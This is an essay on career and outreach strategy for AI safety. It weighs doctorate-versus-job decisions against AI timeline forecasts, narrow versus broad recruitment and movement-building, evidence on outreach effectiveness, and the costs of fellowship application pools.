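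On another view, mathematical training becomes more valuable as AI makes proofs easier, because the tasks left to humans matter more. Suppose a mathematician needs 4 weeks to turn a worry about AI into a precise conjecture, 40 weeks to prove it, and 6 weeks to check that the result applies to real systems. If AI finds the proof in a week, the project takes 11 weeks instead of 50, and the mathematician can finish four to five projects a year instead of one. Scientists already describe a similar shift. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 600 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41 per cent had a longer backlog of untested hypotheses than before, while 25 per cent had a shorter one.

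But higher output per person doesn't mean that the field needs more people. If AI safety has only 20 conjectures a year that are worth working on, it needed 20 mathematicians before and needs four or five now. If it has hundreds, it can use everyone who is good at stating them. The shortage of good definitions in theoretical safety research suggests that the number of worthwhile conjectures depends on how many people can produce them, so the field can probably use more people with this talent, but that is no reason to expect more demand for mathematicians who can only prove conjectures.

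The Fields medallists point out that years of solving problems have also taught people to understand a subject and to form new questions about it. A student who lets AI do all the proofs may never develop the judgement that is supposed to stay valuable. Etingof and Gerovitch accept that AI may eventually become better than people at formulating questions too. The skill could therefore be very valuable for only a few years, so it is important to acquire it quickly.

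A third view is that roles outside research will last longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Nobody can test a management decision or a meeting with a legislator the way software can check a proof, so companies have less to train AI on. Williams suggests that AI might go on solving the hardest problems in mathematics while struggling to plan a wedding. The employers MATS interviewed also expected work with people to become more important.

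This is plausible for work that depends on trust or authority. A minister may want to question a person who will still be responsible for the advice next year. The argument is less convincing for people who mostly draft memos, summarise reports or schedule events, since AI can already do much of that. An organisation might keep its director of operations but not hire assistants. The argument applies more to experienced managers and officials than to beginners.

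### Starting now or taking a doctorate first

Suppose a graduate can either start work in AI safety now and produce one unit of useful research a year, or spend four years on a doctorate, produce nothing useful during that time, and then produce three units a year. If human research stays useful for T years from now, starting at once yields T units and the doctorate yields 3(T − 4). These are equal when T is six, so the doctorate is better only if human research stays useful for more than six years.

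In general, training that takes d years and multiplies yearly output by m is better when T is greater than md/(m − 1). Small changes in the assumptions matter a lot.

| Change to the example | Doctorate is better if research stays useful for more than |
|---|---|
| None | 6 years |
| The student produces half a unit a year during the doctorate | 5 years |
| The doctorate only doubles yearly output | 8 years |
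| The person who starts now reaches two units a year after four years | 8 years |
| The doctorate takes six years | 9 years |
| The doctorate raises yearly output by only 20 per cent | 24 years |

The last row shows that AI can make a doctorate a bad choice even if human research stays useful for decades. If four years of study mainly teach someone to prove things, and AI gives everyone that ability, the doctorate adds little. A doctorate that teaches the student to choose problems and design experiments could still triple their output.

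The first job matters too. Suppose employers stop needing the graduate's junior work after three years, which is within the range MATS reported. If the graduate has learned nothing that employers still want, starting now yields only three units, and the doctorate pulls ahead after five years. But if the graduate has learned to direct AI agents and now produces three units a year, starting now stays six units ahead of the doctorate permanently. A graduate with two job offers should therefore prefer the one with a senior researcher who will criticise their judgement, even if the other pays better.

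### What the forecasts imply

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), from a workshop on automating AI research, notes that some observers see AI's growing part in companies' research as evidence that full automation is coming. Forecasters disagree by decades about when it will arrive. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. In a debate that Patel published in November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, with about a 20 per cent chance that AI improves explosively and surpasses every human expert before 2029.

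For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute also asked when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. If human research stays useful until each forecast date, and the graduate starts at the beginning of 2027, the original example gives these totals.

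| Forecast | Years left | Units from starting now | Units with a doctorate first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, AI research | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Patel, every field | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Erdil, median | 13 | 13 | 27 |
| Superforecasters, median | 20 | 20 | 48 |
| Experts, median | 23 | 23 | 57 |

The later dates probably overstate how long a researcher has. AI may take over safety research long before it beats professionals in every other occupation. The institute also polled its panel in April and May, before most of the year's results in mathematics. One surprise that forecasters had given a 10 per cent chance wouldn't discredit them, but Tao and Metaculus users erred in the same direction. But AI companies can check their models' work more easily in mathematical proof than in any other subject, so Patel may be wrong to expect equally fast progress elsewhere. Human research, particularly judging safety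 results, could also keep some value after AI overtakes it.

A graduate who can't decide between the forecasts can weigh both by how likely they seem. Suppose research stays useful for either 3 years, as Patel's forecast implies, or 13, as Erdil's does. The doctorate loses three units in the first case and gains 14 in the second, so it is better on average if the chance of 13 years is above about 18 per cent. The possible gain is larger than the possible loss because a long career leaves more time to use the training.

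This comparison treats a unit of research as equally valuable in both cases, which may be wrong. If powerful AI arrives in three years, few people will have had time to work on making it safe, and each may matter a great deal. If it arrives in 13 years, many more researchers will have joined, and AI will have helped them. When the two cases are equally likely, starting now is better if a unit is worth more than about 4.7 times as much in the short case. A difference that large is possible, but nobody has a good way to estimate it.

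Forecasts also change faster than anyone can finish a degree. In the week after the Riemann announcement, the odds on a betting market that someone will settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5 per cent to over 50. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solution it can quickly check. Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction, though he thought the earlier odds had been too low.

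It therefore makes sense to prefer plans that can be revised. A doctoral student who works on AI safety from the first year produces something useful even if powerful AI comes early. The student can also review the evidence each year, and would lose at most one unit in the example by leaving after the first. Turning down a good safety job to start a doctorate is harder to reverse, because employers may no longer be hiring for such jobs in four years.

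## Deciding whom to recruit: specialists or a wider public

Someone who runs a course, a student group or a campaign can change the plans of hundreds of people, so a mistake about whom to recruit can do more harm than one graduate's poor career choice. Recruiting workers requires different outreach from winning political support. Political supporters will keep their present jobs but may vote, write to a legislator or join a protest. They can help pass a new law even if they remember only one sentence about AI, but a research fellowship needs people who know much more.

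Much of the disagreement about outreach to non-specialists comes from treating several different activities as one. The table shows which of these activities each main argument is about.

| Argument | Recruiting workers | Winning public support |
|---|---|---|
| A few people produce most research progress | Favours a narrow search | Irrelevant |
| Supervisors are scarce | Limits the number of junior researchers | Irrelevant |
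| Poorly informed newcomers make shared decisions worse | Applies to anyone who helps to set strategy | Applies if supporters decide what a campaign demands |
| Most recruits find no post | Favours a narrow search | Irrelevant |
| Able people rule themselves out | Favours encouraging more people to apply | Irrelevant |
| Politicians respond to large groups | Irrelevant | Favours a broad campaign |

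### The case for a narrow search

If a few people produce most of the progress in research, as seems to happen in science, a recruiter who finds one of them may achieve more than a recruiter who finds fifty ordinary researchers. Each ordinary researcher also needs a supervisor, who then has less time for stronger juniors.

Newcomers affect more people than their supervisors, because a small field settles a lot through discussion, including which projects deserve money and whether it is acceptable to work for an AI company. In a 2026 online discussion, one participant argued that the people with the best strategic judgement saw the danger early and joined before AI was fashionable, so the average quality of judgement falls as awareness grows. Someone else had objected to supporters who repeat the right slogans without understanding them. Such supporters make it harder for a group to reach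 good decisions and easier for opportunists to raise money for worthless projects.

Most recruits also fail to find a place. If a student group persuades 100 typical applicants to aim for a fellowship as selective as MATS, about 94 will have to do something else, some of them after turning down a good internship or changing their degree. On this view, recruiters should put nearly all their effort into finding a few exceptional people and leave everyone else alone.

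### What a narrow search misses

Focusing on exceptional people would be good advice if recruiters could identify them. In 2015 someone gave a first-week university student a copy of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of AI. The student later founded Apollo Research, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a March 2026 essay by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving. Whoever gave out the book could hardly have predicted this. But the grantmaker chose such stories as illustrations, and nobody has collected stories of students who got the book and never opened it.

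The shortage of supervisors limits research much more than other work. Recruiting a good programme manager takes up little of a senior researcher's time and may save some. Even in research, more people are willing to supervise than are trusted to do it. MATS accepted everyone who applied to be a mentor in summer 2022, but only 27 per cent of mentor applicants for its winter 2026 programme.

The worry about shared decisions is harder to answer. One reply in the 2026 discussion was that average competence matters little, because institutions usually let a few competent people decide and everyone else defers to them. The first participant answered that even the early members were far from highly competent, giving the example that they took until late 2025 to write down a fairly obvious distinction between safety problems that decision-makers can easily see and ones they can't. This answer weakens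 the reply, since it leaves nobody very suitable to defer to, but it also weakens the original argument, because a group with poor judgement has less to lose from newcomers.

A closed group can also make bad decisions because its members are too alike. Transformer's April 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a survey from about two years earlier that asked 17 prominent people in AI safety what mistakes the field was making. Their main complaints were that its arguments were too theoretical and that it was too insular. Recruiters can make the field less insular without accepting weaker candidates by looking in more professions. An economist who knows how firms respond to liability law may improve a discussion of whether AI companies should pay for the damage their systems cause, even if she understands less about neural networks than a computer science student. A workshop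 for economists would attract more such people than a general talk or a mathematics contest.

Recruiters disagree most sharply about whether to encourage people to enter the field. In the comments on the Coefficient Giving essay, one participant repeated the old worry that able people rule themselves out. Another had met dozens of people who seemed to be under pressure to work on AI whatever their skills or interests, including some with long experience in other worthwhile work. Both may be right, since they are describing different people. Telling a whole audience that they are probably good enough will help able people who doubt themselves, but it will mislead those being pushed towards work that may not suit them, so it is better to offer everyone a short test of fit.

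Another commenter thought recruiters should already be putting less effort into beginners, and predicted that about half of those who start in the next year would never catch up with AI systems at research. The grantmaker replied that many people, including some university students, had become useful within a year of getting involved, but conceded that the objection has some force for school pupils. The objection applies much less to policy and communications than to research.

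### Whether to build a popular movement

Most of the case for recruiting narrowly doesn't apply to public support, because voters don't need supervisors or jobs in the field. For years the field hardly sought that support. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and that advocates are now turning to social video.

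Transformer's article makes the case for a broad coalition. Leading the Future, a political fundraising network backed by investors and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims to have raised $140 million. Researchers can't match that, but voters, workers and customers also have power. Alex McCoy, who organises the left for the advocacy group Humans First, argues that Congress will inevitably deal with AI, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the law. A March protest in San Francisco against the race to build more powerful AI drew at most a couple of hundred people, and in a 2025 poll, existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. People who care mainly about extinction therefore need allies who care about jobs, children, surveillance or data centres near schools.

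In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues that a public AI safety movement would probably do more harm than good. Useful policies change as the technology changes, but large movements hold on to simple demands. If people had organised in 2023 around a pause at the level of GPT-4, their demand would now be useless. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because they could count deaths and show members what still needed doing. Nobody can observe a fall in extinction risk, so members of an AI safety movement have no such measure and may drift towards more popular causes.

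Leicht also thinks that organised support can be worth less than spontaneous support. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposal that would have stopped American states from regulating AI. Leicht believes they did so partly because they thought the public opposition was genuine. If AI safety donors had organised that opposition, the proposal's supporters could have dismissed it as bought. The experts' opponents would also blame them for whatever the most extreme protesters did.

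A critic answered that a small group in San Francisco has no right to decide who hears about the greatest danger to their families. Leicht replied that anyone may join the debate, and objected only to building popular engagement as a strategy. That objection applies to a donor who pays to set up local protest groups, but not to a researcher who gives a public lecture.

Leicht proposes supporting narrow groups that speak for particular people, such as artists, workers or the young. One example is Encode, a youth organisation that has made progress with legislation against sexual images of children. Such groups are less likely to lose their purpose, but the laws they campaign for may do almost nothing about loss of control. The coalition that Transformer recommends has the same weakness. If it stops a data centre in one county and the company builds it in the next, the allies have won something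 but the risk is unchanged. An organiser who cares about existential risk should therefore ask whether each demand would reduce that risk if the campaign achieved nothing else. Compulsory outside audits of the largest developers might pass this test.

A common demand may be unrealistic. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion among Hollywood writers on strike over AI, residents protesting against a data centre and researchers writing about superintelligence. These groups could still support one another on individual issues, which is close to what Leicht wants.

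Campaigners also have to consider the risk of violence. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about existential risk from AI and reportedly posted 34 messages in the public chat of PauseAI, a campaign group, which condemned the attack. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had earlier parted with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, within about three weeks of hiring him, after clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. He later said he regretted those words. Transformer argues that political organising gives angry people a better outlet, as it did in the climate movement. That is plausible, but one attack is far too little evidence either way. Campaigns should at least decide what their speakers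 may not say before letting anyone speak for them.

### Evidence on changing minds

Supporters of wide outreach sometimes cite a pilot study as proof that it works. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave 100 people in the United States one of four short texts about catastrophic risks from AI. One reported experts' worries, one explained how AI can pursue a goal too literally, one compared humanity to an eight-year-old who has to hire adults, and one told a story about gradually losing control. The survey took three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79 per cent said they were more concerned about the risks, and 81 per cent were more in favour of regulation.

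These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and relatives. No comparison group read about something else, and participants rated the change in their own views immediately after reading. They could choose from three degrees of "more concerned" but only one of "less concerned", so they may have guessed which answer the researcher wanted. The story produced the largest average change, 1.88 on a scale from −1 to 3, compared with 1.24 for the text about literal goals. But if all four texts worked equally well, differences this large among them would still appear by chance about 18 per cent of the time. Wilson also reports a moderate effect on concern, but that statistic measures how much the texts differed from one another, not how much reading them changed participants' views.

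A better study would be cheap. Wilson recruited 80 participants online for $125.71, so 1,000 would cost roughly $1,600 at the same rate. Half could read about an unrelated subject, and everyone could answer the same questions a month later.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, all the videos on the campaign group ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, while one video that it paid an established creator to make got 1.6 million. A campaign without an audience should therefore work with creators who already have one. But nobody knows how many of those viewers changed their minds or took any action.

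### Evidence on changing careers

In 2023, Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked what had most influenced their careers. Sixty per cent named a programme or organisation it funded among their top four influences, and 25 per cent named a university group. Coefficient Giving notes that some respondents came through those same organisations and that all of them knew who was asking. The answers mostly concern 2020 to 2022. Because the survey left out people whom the groups had failed to influence, it can't show how often a university group changes someone's career.

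The organisers of a 2022 course on AI alignment came closer to measuring this. By the time of their follow-up, 123 participants, or 37 per cent, were working roughly full-time on AI safety, compared with 18 at the start. The organisers estimated that only 20 of them, about 6 per cent of all participants, would not have been doing so without the course. That may still be a good result. If each participant spent 40 hours on the course, it took about 660 hours of their time to gain one additional worker.

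BlueDot Impact, which runs courses of 25 to 40 hours, advertises that 25 per cent of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months. This doesn't show how many would have got them anyway. The share who got them because of the course, which is what matters to a donor, is probably a good deal lower.

Programmes with more good applicants than places could find out whom they help by choosing among those applicants at random. Athey (2026) reports a trial of this kind with women in Poland who wanted to move into technology. One programme gave them mentors, and the other had them complete tasks that would prove their skills to employers. A year later, the mentoring programme had raised the share working in technology by 15 percentage points and the other by 11. Different women benefited from each programme, so assigning them by algorithm worked much better than assigning them at random.

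AI safety courses could copy the method, but 20 places would be too few. If 30 per cent of applicants would find work in the field anyway, an organiser would need roughly 160 people in each group to reliably detect a gain of 15 percentage points. Even then, the trial would measure the gain to participants. The field would gain less than that if participants took jobs that equally good people would otherwise have had.

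In a MATS survey answered by 123 alumni, 32 said the programme had improved their skills, 30 mentioned a stronger CV, 24 connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Greater skill makes someone more useful wherever they work, but a better CV or reference mainly helps them beat other candidates. That does the field little good unless it also helps employers choose better. The respondents chose to take part, so they are probably more successful than most alumni.

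### Paying leading mathematicians to switch

The narrowest kind of recruitment aims at a few dozen people. Colbourn (2023), in *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, proposed paying people such as Fields medallists about $5 million each to work on alignment for a year. They would first attend a two-week retreat, with a week of reading and then a week of discussion with researchers, and only those who became interested would go on to the fellowship. Colbourn thought this approach suited alignment better than climate change. A genius who discovered a new source of energy would still need millions of people to build it, whereas someone who solved alignment might only have to convince the few people building the first very powerful system.

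Many people doubted that money would attract top mathematicians. Eliezer Yudkowsky had written that he would gladly pay Terence Tao, but that all his advisers said people of that calibre can't be paid to work on problems that don't interest them. He added that attempts with university professors had already gone badly. Others replied with counter-examples. Abhinav Kumar, who helped solve the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions, left a university post for a hedge fund, and the Chinese company Huawei has recruited four Fields medallists. But the Huawei recruits continued to work on subjects close to their earlier research. Mathematicians will evidently change employers for money, but there is less evidence that they will change subjects.

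Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, switched to AI alignment for a while. In 2022 he wrote that it would take an irresistible technical problem to draw him into the field. Then readers of his blog asked him what it would take, Jan Leike at OpenAI made him an offer, and he agreed to spend a year there. He had known about the subject for years, so the offer may have worked because he was already partly persuaded.

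Yudkowsky also objected that eminent mathematicians may not be as good at alignment. They became famous in a subject where everyone can soon tell whether a result is right. In alignment they would often lack that feedback, and neither they nor their funders could tell good work from bad. Colbourn accepted that this might be true but thought it worth testing, and suggested letting a panel of alignment researchers choose whom to invite. A panel might choose better people, but somebody would still have to judge their work. A reader suggested paying 100 researchers $1 million each and adding a $100 million prize for a solution, but this has the same problem, because the judges would have to recognise a solution.

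The plan could also backfire. A brilliant recruit might decide that building powerful AI is more interesting than making it safe. Or recruits might produce clever but irrelevant papers that other researchers feel obliged to read.

Nobody has tried the full proposal. Colbourn approached several funders privately, but none would pay even for a trial retreat. He later came to think a worldwide moratorium on advanced AI was more urgent. In 2022 P., an anonymous forum user, drafted an email asking Tao to work on alignment and invited others to object before it was sent. Readers objected that the draft told a stranger what he ought to find important, relied on the opinions of people he had no reason to trust, and sent him to a beginners' course. They suggested that someone Tao knew should write instead, with a precise problem from his own field, and warned that a dozen separate emails would use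 up his patience. P. dropped the plan after hearing that someone better placed would approach Tao, and the discussion records no result.

The Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Jacob Tsimerman co-founded, is a cheaper test of a similar idea. Even if it spent all of its initial $10 million on its first semester, 30 visitors would cost about $330,000 each, a fifteenth of Colbourn's figure. If enough mathematicians come for a normal salary, there is no need to pay more. The institute could also give visitors vague problems to see who can make them precise.

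Money may not be the main obstacle for less famous researchers either. One of Colbourn's readers said that AI safety was more of a social scene around San Francisco than a research community, and that many good scientists wouldn't fit in. Writing up open problems to ordinary academic standards would help such people join without adopting the culture. In the discussion of the email to Tao, another participant recommended approaching young people who have done impressive technical work but aren't yet busy or famous. This is probably the best use of a recruiter's time, because a hundred such people are easier to reach than one Fields medallist.

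### The price of a larger pool

Suppose a fellowship has 20 places and attracts 400 applicants, and a publicity campaign raises that to 4,000. The fellowship now rejects 3,980 people instead of 380. If each application takes ten hours, the extra 3,600 applicants spend 36,000 hours applying. At 1,800 hours per working year, that is 20 years of work, or one year for every place.

To make up for this, each of the 20 fellows would have to contribute the equivalent of an extra year's work compared with the person they displaced, assuming that applicants' time is as valuable as fellows' time. A fellow who stays in the field for five years would have to be 20 per cent better than that person, and one who stays for ten years would have to be 10 per cent better.

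Choosing 20 people from 400 applicants means taking the top 5 per cent, and choosing 20 from 4,000 means taking the top 0.5 per cent. If scores follow a bell curve, the 20 chosen from the larger pool score 0.83 standard deviations higher on average. Their performance rises by less, because scores predict it imperfectly. With a correlation of 0.42, as for structured interviews in ordinary jobs, the gain is 0.83 × 0.42, or about 0.35 standard deviations. The value of that gain depends on how much applicants differ and on whether the extra ones are as promising as the first 400.

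| Extra applicants as promising as the first 400 | Differences in performance | How much better the 20 are | Years in the field needed to make up for the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Moderate | 12% | 8 |
| All | As large as in scientists' citations | 35% | 3 |
| One in ten | Moderate | 4% | 27 |
| One in ten | As large as in scientists' citations | 10% | 10 |

"Moderate" means a standard deviation of half the average. The last two rows assume that the less promising applicants never get in. Publicity is therefore worthwhile if it reaches people like those who already apply, especially if a few are far better than the rest, but very wasteful if it mostly reaches people with little chance of getting in.

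Even these gains may be too high. MATS concludes from its data that applications can help identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but that ranking applicants within the top fifth is largely guesswork. In the example, everyone chosen from either pool is in the top twentieth, where this problem applies. More competition also gives applicants more reason to learn what selectors reward. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* shows applications rising from 878 to 2,210 in four rounds. Mentors' ratings of fellows stayed flat, but the largest round has no ratings yet, and mentors may have raised their standards.

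The easiest way to reduce the time applicants spend is to shorten the first stage. If all 4,000 people fill in a one-hour form and only the best 400 do the other nine hours, the campaign takes up an extra 3,600 hours of applicants' time instead of 36,000. Each fellow then has to be only 2 per cent better over five years to make up for that time. The short form will miss some good people, but selectors should lose fairly little if they are better at spotting weak applications than at ranking strong ones.

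The hours spent are only a rough measure of the burden of applying. Some applicants learn from the exercise or reuse their answers, and a student's spare evening may be worth less than a researcher's working day. But the calculation leaves out the disappointment and the other plans people put off while they wait for an answer.

### Different messages for different people

*extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that campaigners should not open with extinction when they speak to the public. Part of its case is that people should have a say in decisions that bind them, and companies and investors are shaping the rules for a technology that will affect everyone. A listener can agree with this without having an opinion about superintelligence. Sherman recommends starting with parents who worry about their children and neighbours who worry about a data centre.

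But campaigners needn't hide the risk of extinction. The same essay describes experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, in which reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. The results don't show which danger campaigners should mention first. A campaign that never mentions extinction may attract supporters who feel deceived when they learn why its founders started it.

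Who delivers the message also matters. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for people who make videos about AI safety, relies on creators who already know how to speak to their viewers. A legislator's assistant needs a two-page explanation of one bill and the name of someone to call with questions. A mathematician needs a precise problem and an honest account of why solving it might not help. All of these people could hear the same facts about the risk, but in a different order and followed by a different request.

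Recruits, unlike voters, need an accurate idea of their chances. A poster for a fellowship could give last year's number of applicants and places, how long the form takes and what successful applicants had already done. This would put some people off, including a few who should have applied, so it helps to add that a first attempt takes only an hour.

### People who are turned away

MATS found that many rejected applicants apply again, so they are a large part of the field's future supply of candidates. Two research organisations turned Ryan Kidd down before he took part in the MATS pilot. A programme that treats rejected applicants carelessly may lose some good future candidates.

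A useful rejection arrives quickly and tells the applicant how far they got. If a mentor wanted an applicant but couldn't take them, the programme should say so, because this is good evidence of fit and the applicant will otherwise treat the rejection like any other. A programme with thousands of applicants can't write personal comments for the rest, but it can tell them which requirement they most clearly lacked. Kairos has tried to word its decisions so that people who might do better elsewhere consider other options, while those who tend to read too much into a rejection don't give up. These two groups need different letters, and a programme that can't tell which group an applicant is in should say so and suggest a quick test to find out.

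Organisers should also avoid telling everyone to keep applying. A nurse or a teacher who has spent two years applying for positions in the field may need to hear that returning to their profession is a respectable decision, and that they can still vote, give money or explain the risk to people who trust them. A student group can make this easier to hear by inviting former members who left for other careers to speak, alongside those who won fellowships.
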